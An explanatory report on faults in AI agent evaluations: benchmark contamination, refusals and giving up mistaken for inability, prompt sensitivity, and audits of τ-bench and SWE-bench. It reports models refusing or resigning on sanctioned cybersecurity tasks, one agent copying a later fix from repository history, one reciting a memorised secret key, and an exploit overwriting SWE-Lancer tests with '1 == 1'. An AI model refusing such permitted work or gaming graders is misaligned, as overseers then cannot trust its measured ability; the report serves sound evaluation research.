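In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fixing a bug in Django, a web framework, as part of SWE-bench Verified. It searched the project's version history and found a later change whose title described the same bug. It wrote that its copy of the code did not yet have this fix and that this was what it needed to implement. It opened the change at message 69 and by message 86 had written an identical patch, including the comments. The human grade was 3.

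This case is unusually clear because the transcript shows the agent finding the solution, reading it and then reproducing it. The matching comments are especially strong evidence of copying, since two programmers might well write the same line of code but would rarely explain it in the same words. To learn whether Sonnet 4.6 could have fixed the bug by itself, an evaluator would have to delete the later history and run the task again.

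In the other transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 had to attack D-Tale, a program for viewing data in a web browser. D-Tale uses a secret key to sign the cookies that identify its users, so anyone with the key can forge these cookies. D-Tale's public source code contained the key. The agent said it would find the key there, but instead stated it from memory and used it to pass. The human reviewer and both scanners gave this a grade of 1, for potential but inconclusive evidence of a violation.

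The agent almost certainly remembered the key, because it appeared in neither the instructions nor the tool outputs. The reviewers were unsure whether this was a violation or fair use of public knowledge, and more evidence about the run wouldn't have settled the question. The pass should count if the evaluation measures how much damage a model could do with known vulnerabilities, because a real attacker's model would remember the key too. It provides very little evidence if the evaluation measures whether a model can work out an attack on unfamiliar software. CAISI's current rules for CVE-Bench allow agents to read the target's source code but not to look up analyses of the vulnerability. Those rules would have allowed the agent to read the key in the source, but they don't mention remembering it.

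Changing the benchmark can settle some cases like this. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes a revision that generates the benchmark's secrets at runtime, in case new models learned the old ones in training. An agent that recites an old secret will fail. But if the publicly known key is the weakness, as it seems to be in D-Tale, replacing it with a random one would remove the vulnerability the task tests.

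### How reliable are statistical tests for contamination?

Often the transcript has no line showing that the answer was leaked or remembered, or the evaluator has no transcript. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests for signs that a model has seen a whole set of questions before. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that these tests often flag models that haven't seen the questions and miss models that have.

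One popular test gives a model the first part of a question and checks whether it can complete the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this test raises a false alarm, using seven models and 60 recent problems from AIME, a mathematics contest. When the models saw the first 60% of each problem, they never completed one exactly. When they saw 80%, they did so in 8.6% of cases. Three of the models might have seen the 2025 problems, but the rate was still 6.2% on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. These false alarms occur because AIME problems often end with a short request, such as "Find m+n", that a model can guess without having seen the problem.

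The same test can miss real exposure. Wu and colleagues, whom Anand cites, found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark, it completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. A model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further completed only 2.6%. The second model may still benefit from the leaked problems even though it can no longer recite them, but Anand notes that this isn't proven.

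Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three other tests on 25 models and got the right result in only 201 of 335 cases (60%). One test, LLM Dataset Inference, compares a model's familiarity with the suspect questions and with questions it can't have seen. Under controlled conditions it was right in 28 of 32 cases. On OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, it wrongly indicated that all three model sizes had been trained on parts of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. This was probably because the comparison questions differed in difficulty or style, which registered as a difference in familiarity. The test needs unseen questions that closely match the suspect ones, and auditors of public benchmarks seldom have them.

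Later training can also hide evidence of a leak. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained a model on half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions, and then tried ten detection methods. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random leaked question above a random unseen one; guessing would score 50%. The best method reached 89%, and several simpler ones about 73%. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean data then made the leak harder to detect, yet the model still scored 5 points higher on average than one trained without leaked questions. When the leaked questions were instead used in the final training of an already strong reasoning model, almost every method scored close to 50%.

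A test that finds nothing may also have had too few questions to work with. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest leaked share of a benchmark that a test can detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (*e* × √*m*)

Here *m* is the number of questions, and *e* is the average difference in test score between seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. If *e* is 0.5, the test can reliably detect a leak in a 500-question benchmark only if at least 22% of the questions leaked. For the 30 problems of one year's AIME, at least 91% must have leaked. These numbers are rough, because the formula proved unreliable at small sample sizes in trials by Shihab and colleagues. But they illustrate why "no evidence of contamination" means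 little unless the auditor also reports how large a leak the test could have found.

Benchmark designers can avoid some of these problems by preparing before release. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) proposes that they publish one watermarked rephrasing of each question and keep others private. An auditor can later check whether a model assigns higher probability to the public wording than to the private ones. Since all the versions ask the same thing, a difference in difficulty can't cause a false alarm. On models that hadn't seen the TriviaQA benchmark's questions, the test gave p-values between 0.52 and 0.94, far above the level that would suggest contamination. The method can't help with a benchmark whose original wording is already public.

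## When do refusals and prompt wording look like inability?

A model that declines a task usually scores zero, the same as a model that can't do it. The transcripts differ, but nobody reads all of them in a large evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) gives the most detailed account of evaluators finding refusals hidden in their own scores.

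### 6,390 transcripts

AISI ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts per task, producing 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two developers, and AISI labels them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5 instead of naming them. The tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the agent attacks a system or takes a program apart to find a hidden string, the flag. One of the agent's tools, "submit", checked whether a string was the flag, and the agent could use it any number of times. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, ran out of context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Whenever the model wrote a message without calling a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue.

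The headline result was that the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

The team began by reading a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks. Models B4 and B5 openly refused or set off their developer's policy warnings. B4 typed its refusals into the submit tool, possibly because the scaffold expected a tool call at every turn. The tool could only record each refusal as another wrong guess at the flag.

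Next the team plotted the length of every transcript. Most had between 100 and 800 messages, and the shorter ones tended to be successes. But about 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". Kirgis and colleagues describe a hard refusal as the model abruptly ending the evaluation, but B4 kept refusing for hundreds of messages. An evaluator who looked only for suspiciously short failures would have missed these refusals.

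B4 called the submit tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. A keyword search found a stock refusal phrase in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's. It also found a usage-policy flag in 31% of B5's transcripts.

The team also had GPT-4.1 label messages one at a time, and this scan found almost no refusals from B5. Both results can be right, because the scan covered ten transcripts per model for unsolved tasks and could easily miss a model that refuses in one attempt out of ten. The B5 results support AISI's recommendation to check results by several methods.

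Kirgis and colleagues cite this study as a case in which evaluators underestimated their models. AISI, which didn't rerun the tasks with the refusals fixed, concludes more cautiously that B4 might have scored much higher, but that it can't tell from the data whether any of the models would have solved more tasks.

### Refusing or giving up

B4 gave a *hard refusal*, in which the model openly declines the task. In a *soft refusal*, the model stops working on the task without openly declining it. A1, B2 and B3 did this after an initial attempt. They called the task impossible, asked the user for help, gave the user instructions, or summarised their progress and made no more tool calls. A1 wrote a long farewell to "My dearest friend", in which it blamed its lack of access to the program files. B2 thanked the user for participating and said goodbye.

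A message like this has at least three possible causes. The model may have politely refused to help with hacking. It may have run out of approaches to try. Or the files may really have been missing, which would be a fault in the environment.

AISI's data can't separate these causes. On unsolved tasks, the scan found statements such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided" in 20–60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3. But an unskilled model would also give up on tasks it can't solve. AISI's shorter summary, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, calls the behaviour "resigning" and treats it as a difference in perseverance, which isn't quite unwillingness or inability.

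Checking a model's stated reason for giving up can help an evaluator distinguish refusal from inability. If A1 reports that a file is missing, the evaluator can look for it. The evaluator can also give the model harmless puzzles of similar difficulty. If the model gives up just as often on those, it is probably not refusing because the task involves hacking.

The most useful test is to change the prompt. AISI thought that adjusting its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a run) and its "carry on" message might make the models use tools more often, but it didn't test this. If adding one sentence gets the model working again in almost every case, and the model then solves the tasks, the failures were spurious in METR's sense, even if the evaluator doesn't know why the model had stopped.

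### The arithmetic of refusals

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 35 pass, 35 fail after a real try and 30 are refusals. The reported pass rate is 35%. Among the 70 real attempts, it is 35/70, or 50%. If *q* is the share of the refused attempts that the model would have passed had it tried, the true rate is

(35 + 30*q*) / 100.

| Share of refused attempts the model would have passed (*q*) | True pass rate |
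| --- | --- |
| 0% | 35% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 59% |
| 100% | 65% |

The true rate can therefore lie anywhere from 35% to 65%. Dropping the refusals and reporting 50% assumes that *q* is 50%, which holds only if the refused tasks are about as hard for the model as the rest. They could well be harder, since expert-level tasks may look more like real attacks and so trigger more refusals. They could also be easier, if the model refuses mainly when the instructions make the attack obvious.

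B4 may have refused the hardest tasks most often. On ten tasks that no model solved, B4 barely used the command line or Python in seven of the ten transcripts that AISI plotted, plausibly because it was refusing. That is well above its overall refusal rate of about 30%. Ten transcripts is a small sample, but if the pattern is real, excluding B4's refusals would overstate its ability.

How much refusals lower a score also depends on how they are spread across tasks. AISI's headline figure counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that passes each task 20% of the time when it tries would solve about 89% of tasks by this measure. If it refuses a random 30% of attempts, the figure falls to 78%. If it always refuses the same 30% of tasks, the figure falls to 62%, because it refuses every extra attempt at those tasks too.

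Benchmarks treat refusals differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, counts them as failures in the Cybench score and reports the refusal rate alongside it. In the example above, this would give a score of 35% and a refusal rate of 30%. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) excludes refused runs from the pass rate, which would give 50% in the same example. *PentestEval* (2025) reruns refused tasks and doesn't count the refusals as failures of ability. If the model doesn't refuse again, rerunning replaces an assumption about *q* with a measurement. Refusals had little effect in that study because there were only 6 in 648 runs.

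The best of these options for testing ability is to rerun the test with a prompt that gets the model to engage. If that fails, it is most honest to report the range. The 35% measures how often an ordinary user would get the task done with the model as it is, which is different from the model's ability.

All of these methods need to detect refusals first. *Beyond Success Rate* counts a message as a refusal if it contains a phrase of apology, inability or policy and no tool call. B4 mostly refused through a tool call, so this rule would have missed most of its refusals. Rules that match stock phrases will also miss soft refusals in unusual words. This is one reason to use a language model as the detector, as researchers have done with Cybench transcripts.

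Some refusals come from a separate filter that the provider runs, not from the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* counts these separately from the model's own refusals. The difference matters for estimating danger, because the provider's filter wouldn't stop someone who stole a copy of the model.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 13% of its hard challenges, while most models refused almost none. A model that refuses 13% of tasks and passes half of the rest scores 43.5%, which would rank it below a model that never refuses and passes 45%. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, ask that benchmark papers count refusals as a separate category, which would at least let readers see such cases.

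### Conflicting instructions

The wording of a prompt can also make a model fail a task it is willing and able to do. The clearest cases involve two instructions that can't both be followed. An agent typically gets instructions from both the benchmark and the scaffold, often written by people who never saw each other's text.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found conflicting instructions on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research. The benchmark tells the agent to return an empty answer if it can't find the information, but the scaffold told it to return an answer and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Claude Opus 4 was asked for the smallest house sold in Prince Edward Island over a certain period and couldn't confirm one. It marked the attempt as unsuccessful and explained at length what was missing. The grader ignored the marker and treated the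 explanation as a wrong answer.

A single instruction can also make a model look less capable than it is. AssistantBench agents are instructed to "not guess", and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but didn't give an answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. That failure is spurious if the benchmark is meant to measure only research skill, since the model had done the research, but it is real if the benchmark is also meant to measure whether an agent can judge when it knows enough.

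Which of two conflicting instructions a model follows can depend on details unrelated to the task. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) pairs of incompatible instructions, such as two styles for naming the fields in a file. They kept the text fixed and changed only its position and packaging. Among replies that followed either instruction, 72–95% followed the first when both were in one message, compared with 23–63% when they were in separate messages. A scaffold that merges two messages into one could therefore change which instruction an agent follows, and so change its score.

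A keyword search found that at most 2.92% of the models' replies flagged the conflict or hedged. The study didn't include the largest closed models, which may do better. An evaluator shouldn't rely on the agent to flag such conflicts, and needs to compare the benchmark's instructions with the scaffold's.

### Format and wording

Changing the wording or format of a prompt can change a model's score even when the task stays the same and the prompt contains no conflict. This effect is called *prompt sensitivity*.

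*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy changes when only the prompt's formatting changes, such as the capitals in a label like "Passage", the colon or space after it, or the way the options are numbered. It tried ten formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and recorded the spread, which is the best accuracy minus the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76 points on one task. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. If either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that a different format would reverse the result by at least 2 points.

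These are old models, and Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which valid option the model assigned the highest probability, rather than grading written answers. When they compared the start of the model's output with the expected answer, the spreads were even larger. The grading method therefore affected the results, and the models' answers may have changed less than their scores.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Flaw or Artifact?* by giving seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 different wordings. Where they could, they scored each model both with a rigid method and with a language model that judged whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities of the answer options. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the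 wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language-model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models was also more stable with the judge, with an average correlation between wordings of 0.92 instead of 0.30.

The paper's best evidence comes from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Its rule-based grader uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal. The rankings on MATH were equally stable under both methods (0.96), so the problem was limited to rules that missed correct answers written in a different form.

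But a stable average can hide many changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions per benchmark in all 12 wordings. The verdict was the same across all wordings for only 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The gains and losses roughly cancel in the total, but an evaluator who cares about one particular task, such as whether a model can carry out a certain attack, can't rely on that cancellation.

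### Is the model at fault after all?

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, argue that newer models are still sensitive to changes that preserve a question's meaning. They made such changes to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each type of change, the table gives the largest drop in accuracy, in points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
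| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

This contradicts Hua and colleagues less than it seems to. They varied the instructions and the answer format, and the closest match in the table is paraphrase, which lowered most models' scores only slightly. GPT-5 lost more, but it ran with almost no reasoning. Damaged text, by contrast, lowered every model's score. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in both studies, and Romanou and colleagues point out that its tidy prose may be easier for models than real users' prose.

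The measured drops are probably somewhat larger than the true ones. Each figure uses the worst of several versions, and each version ran only once, so some of the loss may be due to chance. The models also had to reply with a letter, so a badly formatted reply could in principle have lost them a point.

Romanou and colleagues also report that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in performance, which needs some unpacking. They split the variance in right and wrong answers into two parts:

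total variance = variance between questions + variance between versions of the same question.

The second part, divided by the total, is the model's brittleness. If a model always gets 95 of a benchmark's 100 questions right, and gets the other five right in half of their versions, its brittleness is 51%, yet its average score is 97.5% and can never fall below 95%. High brittleness can thus mean that the model has nearly solved the benchmark and only its results on borderline questions still vary. Romanou and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks that modern models have almost saturated.

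Other recent measurements are small. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model, varied the wording, the level of detail, the position of the problem and the answer format. It averaged eight runs per prompt, which removes much of the chance variation. For three open models on four benchmarks, the standard deviation between prompts was always below 2 points. (The gap between the best and worst prompt would be larger, so this isn't directly comparable with the spreads of Sclar and colleagues.)

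Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models and found that small changes to a prompt can greatly disturb a model's internal processing even when its output stays the same. This supports the view that the models themselves are sensitive, but these disturbances don't affect the score unless the answer changes.

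On this evidence, rigid grading explains much of the sensitivity to rephrased instructions, at least in average scores. Sensitivity to typos and damaged text seems to come mostly from the models themselves.

### Telling the explanations apart

An evaluator can check a particular evaluation without settling the general dispute. They can run the same tasks in several wordings, keep all the outputs, and have a person or a well-checked language model regrade them for meaning. Repeating one wording several times shows how much the results vary by chance.

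| What the evaluator sees | Likely cause | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answers mean the same in every wording, but the verdicts differ | Rigid grading | Repair the grader and rescore the saved outputs |
| The answers themselves become wrong in some wordings, and stay wrong on repeated runs | A model sensitive to the prompt | Report the range over several wordings |
| Results differ as much between repeats of one wording as between wordings | Chance | Run more attempts |
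| The agent follows one instruction and breaks another | Conflicting instructions | Remove the conflict and rerun |

Regrading needs no new runs, so it makes sense to do it first. It should cover the answers that passed as well as those that failed.

If the model really does answer differently under a new wording, the evaluator still has to decide whether the failures are spurious. A single rewording that helps on nearly all tasks is a simple repair in METR's sense. If each task needs its own wording, the evaluator is probably just picking out lucky runs. For example, if a model gets a question right 20% of the time regardless of wording, trying 12 wordings once each gives a 93% chance of at least one right answer. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing the wording on practice tasks and keeping it fixed for the test set.

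## How do experienced evaluators find a fault that nobody has listed?

Someone had to find each of the faults described so far before it had a name. AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how harmful agents can be, had a fault that few people would have thought to list. Its error messages showed full file paths with folder names such as "/benchmark/", so a model that read them could tell it was in a test. According to Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, researchers discovered this only later.

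Their guide collects current practice from several organisations that test AI models. Together with METR's guidelines and a few published audits, it suggests that evaluators find new faults in roughly five steps:

1. Form an expectation of how the model should score, overall and on each task.
2. Notice a result that departs from it.
3. Choose transcripts that might explain the departure, and read them.
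4. Propose a cause.
5. Repair the suspected cause, rerun the task and see whether the result changes.

Dubois and colleagues work through an example using Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The agents' scores were unexpectedly low, so the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts. They saw agents call key steps "too dangerous" or stop halfway, which suggested refusals. A keyword search found a few more cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. Later, while checking their labels by hand, they noticed that some agents gave up by calling the puzzle unsolvable or blaming the environment. Their definition of a refusal hadn't covered this, so they changed it.

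They mention rerunning the refused puzzles as a possible next step but don't report doing so. Refusals are therefore a likely but unconfirmed cause of the low scores, as in AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts.

### Knowing what to expect

To notice that a score is too low, an evaluator needs some idea of what it should have been. METR suggests running a well-known model (GPT-4, in 2024) through the whole procedure first and checking that its score is reasonable. A new model also shouldn't be noticeably worse than older ones at basics such as following instructions and using tools.

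METR also lists warning signs that don't depend on any particular fault:

| What the evaluator sees | What may be wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Repeated runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 | The instructions have several plausible meanings, the task or agent sometimes crashes, the elicitation is poor, or a lucky guess earns a high score |
| One task scores much better than others of similar difficulty | The difficulty estimate is wrong, or the task's results vary too much |
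| The agent often fails even easy tasks | The elicitation is poor |
| The agent sometimes passes very hard tasks | A lucky guess may be enough |
| The agent does much better on the practice tasks than on the test set, and fails in different ways | The evaluators have fitted the agent too closely to the practice tasks |
| The total score drops after evaluators exclude or rerun some attempts | The evaluators may be trying to make the model look weak |

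The six scores in the first row average 3.3, but no run scored between 3 and 7. The agent either nearly solved the task or got almost nowhere. Environment crashes in four of the six runs could explain this, but the scores could also be valid. If the task depends on one early decision that the agent gets right a third of the time, the results will look much the same. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations, but someone who knows the task can often tell which is more likely.

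A wrong answer key may produce no such variation, because a capable agent can score 0 every time.

When tasks have a known order of difficulty, METR expects success rates to follow a reversed S-curve, from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly 0% on the hardest. If success doesn't fall with difficulty, some results may be spurious. But the difficulty ratings could also be wrong, since tasks that are hard for people aren't always hard for a model.

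### Choosing transcripts to read

METR recommends reading every test run in which the agent fell short of the best possible score. That is practical for a small set of tasks, but a large evaluation produces far more text than a team can read. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend sampling, either at random or from places where a fault is likely to show:

- failures on tasks that the model should have been able to solve, especially if it solved harder ones;
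- tasks with very different scores on repeated runs, and runs that only just passed or failed;
- runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, or came close to the limit on steps;
- successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which may have used a shortcut.

They also suggest reading a mix of long and short transcripts, including both passes and failures. To get through more transcripts, a reader can look at only the start and end of some, or at about five turns on either side of a suspicious moment.

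Reading the suspicious cases first finds faults faster, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. It also misses faults that leave none of these signs. To find those, an evaluator has to read a fairly large random sample and recognize the fault when it appears. If a fault affects 5% of runs, a random sample of 20 transcripts has a 64% chance of including at least one affected run, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance.

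### The audit of τ-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues' audit of τ-bench's airline tasks follows the first four steps in unusual detail. The team had results from 13 models on the 50 tasks, in which a language model plays the customer. An agent's score was the share of tasks it passed in all five runs.

The team looked for tasks with success rates below 5% across all agents, and for tasks that more capable agents failed relatively more often. The second pattern is much stranger, since extra ability should help, while a task that almost every agent fails may just be hard.

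A wrong answer key can produce this pattern. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon paper that includes a separate audit of the same benchmark, describes a task about a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows compensation only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. The customer wants to do neither, but the answer key requires the agent to send a $150 certificate. As a result, an agent that follows the policy fails and one that gives in to the complaint can pass.

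Kirgis and colleagues used the suspicious tasks to develop a five-step rubric, which blames the benchmark for a result only if

1. the run counted as a failure,
2. the agent complied with the written policy,
3. the agent reasonably followed the customer's instructions,
4. the answer key conflicts with the policy or the database, or the instructions have several reasonable meanings, and
5. this is the best explanation of the failure.

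Two language models applied the rubric to transcripts, and then the team checked each task by hand. The 25 faulty tasks fell into three groups:

- In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify.
- Eight had ambiguous instructions. In one, the customer's request depended on whether a certificate would be "wasted", but nothing defined the word.
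- Eight had database or grading errors. In one, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

Like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, this one started from failures, so it couldn't expose undeserved passes.

### Broken tasks or hard ones?

When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark had hidden about half of what the agents could do. The rise alone doesn't support this. Half of the tasks remained, so if *x* is the average score on the removed half,

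20.8 = (40.0 + *x*) / 2, and *x* = 1.6.

The agents had therefore failed almost completely on the removed tasks. With the same overall score, zero on those tasks would have meant an average of 41.6% on the rest, only slightly above the actual 40.0%. Removing 25 sound but extremely hard tasks would have raised the score just as much, and a search that starts with tasks nearly everyone fails is likely to find some sound ones. The case for the exclusions therefore depends on the task-by-task review, which gives a specific reason for each. Even if all 25 reasons are right, 40.0% is the agents' score on the other tasks, and they might do better or worse on repaired versions of the faulty ones.

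The same problem affects *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a related paper by many of the same researchers. It uses the 26 tasks that remained after Amazon's audit. On these tasks, accuracy was higher and the agents' stated confidence matched their results better. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an agent looks overconfident when it solves a task but an incorrect answer key marks it as failed. That is plausible, but an agent that really was overconfident on hard tasks would also look less overconfident once those tasks were removed.

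Repairing the tasks and running them again is a better test. Cuadron and colleagues did this with all 50 and reported the average success rate over three runs:

| Model | Original tasks | Repaired tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

Since no tasks were dropped, these gains can't come from leaving out the hard ones. GPT-5 also moved from last place to first, which fits the idea that the old answer keys penalised agents for doing the right thing. (The original scores are close enough that their order could be chance.)

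Some of the gain may come from easier tasks, though, because Cuadron and colleagues also added detail to 31 of the 50 customer instructions, which they judged to be under-specified. An under-specified instruction might have a customer ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two cards on file. Results on the benchmark's retail tasks suggest that the added detail wasn't the main cause. In those tasks, 53 of 115 instructions had the same problem, but the repairs raised scores by only about 3 to 9 points.

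Repairs to Terminal-Bench give further reason to suspect tasks that no agent solves. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. One task required a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL. After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, and the agents' ranking changed little. According to the Terminal-Bench release notes (2026), agents now solve several tasks that none had solved before, and no task remains unsolved.

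### Two audits of the same 50 tasks

Kirgis and colleagues learned of Amazon's audit only after finishing their own, so the two lists offer a rare measure of how well experts agree. Both teams flagged 20 tasks and both cleared 21. Kirgis and colleagues alone flagged five, and Amazon alone flagged four. That is agreement on 41 of 50 tasks, where random flagging at the same rates would give about 25. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, comes to

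(41 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 0.64.

This is good agreement, but either team working alone would have missed several tasks on the other's list.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faulty tasks both teams missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives 25 × 24 / 20 = 30 faulty tasks here. The two lists together contain 29, so only about one would be missing. But this assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that neither team raised false alarms. Both teams will tend to miss faults that are hard to see, and the estimate can't include those.

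The four tasks that only Amazon flagged probably have some flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that applied the rubric, flagged nine of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues had cleared, including all four of these. Nine tasks chosen at random would include all four just 1% of the time. The human reviewers may have seen the same flaws and judged them too minor to count.

How well the teams agree also depends on which of Amazon's counts one uses. The comparison uses the 24 tasks with corrected answer keys, not the 31 with under-specified instructions. Some of the 24 corrections may not affect scores. One allows the same three edits to a booking in different orders, although the grader mainly checks the final state of the database. If the original answer keys had made every agent fail all 24 tasks, the highest possible score on the original benchmark would have been 52%, but GPT-5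 reached 62.6% with the help of a safeguard that Cuadron and colleagues were testing.

An expert's repair can also be questionable. In one task, a customer says that the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original answer key had the agent look up the booking without cancelling it. Cuadron and colleagues changed the key so that the agent then cancels it, but they don't explain how looking up the booking would confirm the approval. A reviewer who thinks agents should resist unverified claims might prefer the original key.

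Still, Sierra, which owns the benchmark, accepted much of the criticism. Its *τ³-Bench*, announced in 2026, includes revised airline tasks, and Sierra credits outside audits, especially Amazon's, for many of the changes.

### What is already a rule

A program can do much of the early work. It can flag tasks with a success rate below 5%, find tasks where stronger agents do worse than weaker ones, and list runs that hit a limit or vary widely. Once someone proposes a cause, fixing it and rerunning the task is also a fairly mechanical check.

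However, the rules don't supply the expectation. To apply them, an evaluator has to know roughly what current agents can do. A 5% threshold was useful on τ-bench, where the agents handled many similar tasks well. But when CORE-Bench was new and the best agents scored around 20%, a task that nobody solved was probably just hard.

Proposing a cause is harder to reduce to a rule. A reader could recognize that the cabin-upgrade tool was broken only if they expected an upgrade to change the cabin as well as the price. An evaluator could now add "check that every tool does what its name promises" to a list, but someone had to notice the broken tool first. Even a written rubric contains words that require judgment, such as "reasonably". With the same rubric, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, and the human team flagged 25.

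But most of the τ-bench faults don't seem to require rare skill to confirm. A patient reader who has never studied agent transcripts could see that an answer key conflicts with a written policy. The experts' main advantage may have been knowing where to look, and it is easy to teach others the rule of searching for tasks that stronger agents fail more often than weaker ones.

No published study appears to have compared experienced evaluators with novices at this work. Dubois and colleagues say that much of what the field knows about reading transcripts comes from informal experiments and anecdotes, and they call for rigorous comparisons of methods. The two τ-bench audits don't provide this comparison, because nobody measured how closely careful beginners would have agreed with the experts. The 20 tasks that both teams flagged and the 21 that both cleared would suit such a study, as long as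 the participants hadn't seen the published lists.

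## What do written checklists for AI evaluations catch, and what do they miss?

If experts find faults mainly because they know where to look, a written list of those places should give others much of that advantage. Zhu and colleagues tried to write such a list, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They started with 78 benchmarks, nearly all used by eight large AI companies between January 2024 and March 2025, and narrowed these to 17 that test agents. They collected good practices and known faults from the 17, then added advice from research on software testing and lessons from building their own benchmarks.

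The checklist has 43 items: 10 on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on what a benchmark's designers report. Each outcome item applies only to certain types of grader, so an assessor skips the items that don't apply to the benchmark's grader. SWE-bench Verified, which grades with software tests, has two applicable outcome items, while τ-bench has eight. A benchmark's score for each part is the share of applicable items it meets.

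### Three items and one bug

One SWE-bench task concerns a bug in seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values failed when some values were missing. A correct fix drops a pair if either value is missing, but in the benchmark's test data, the same rows lack both values. One agent's patch removed the missing x values and the missing y values separately, and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths. It passed the test, but it would fail on data where only one x value is missing.

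Here is how three of the checklist's items apply to this task:

- **"Versions of all tools (e.g., Python) are clearly specified."** The project's files list the versions, so anyone can award the point.
- **"Measures quality of test cases using objective metrics."** One such metric is code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Someone would have to run a coverage tool, which would probably miss the problem, because the test does run the repaired lines.
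- **The implementation is "free of vulnerabilities that could be exploited to pass evaluations without completing tasks".** It isn't, since a wrong patch passes. But to know that, the assessor has to think of data with only one value missing, which the test doesn't cover.

### Results for ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the 17 benchmarks. Seven failed at least one task validity item, seven failed at least one outcome validity item, and none met every reporting item. Only one benchmark's designers had reported a trivial agent's score, so the do-nothing agent's success on τ-bench could go unnoticed.

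The most serious fault was in SWE-Lancer, where agents add features to software and fix bugs. Its tests were in a password-protected ZIP file, but an agent could list and overwrite the file's contents without the password. The agent could replace the tests with a statement that is always true, such as 1 == 1, and score 100% without doing any of the tasks.

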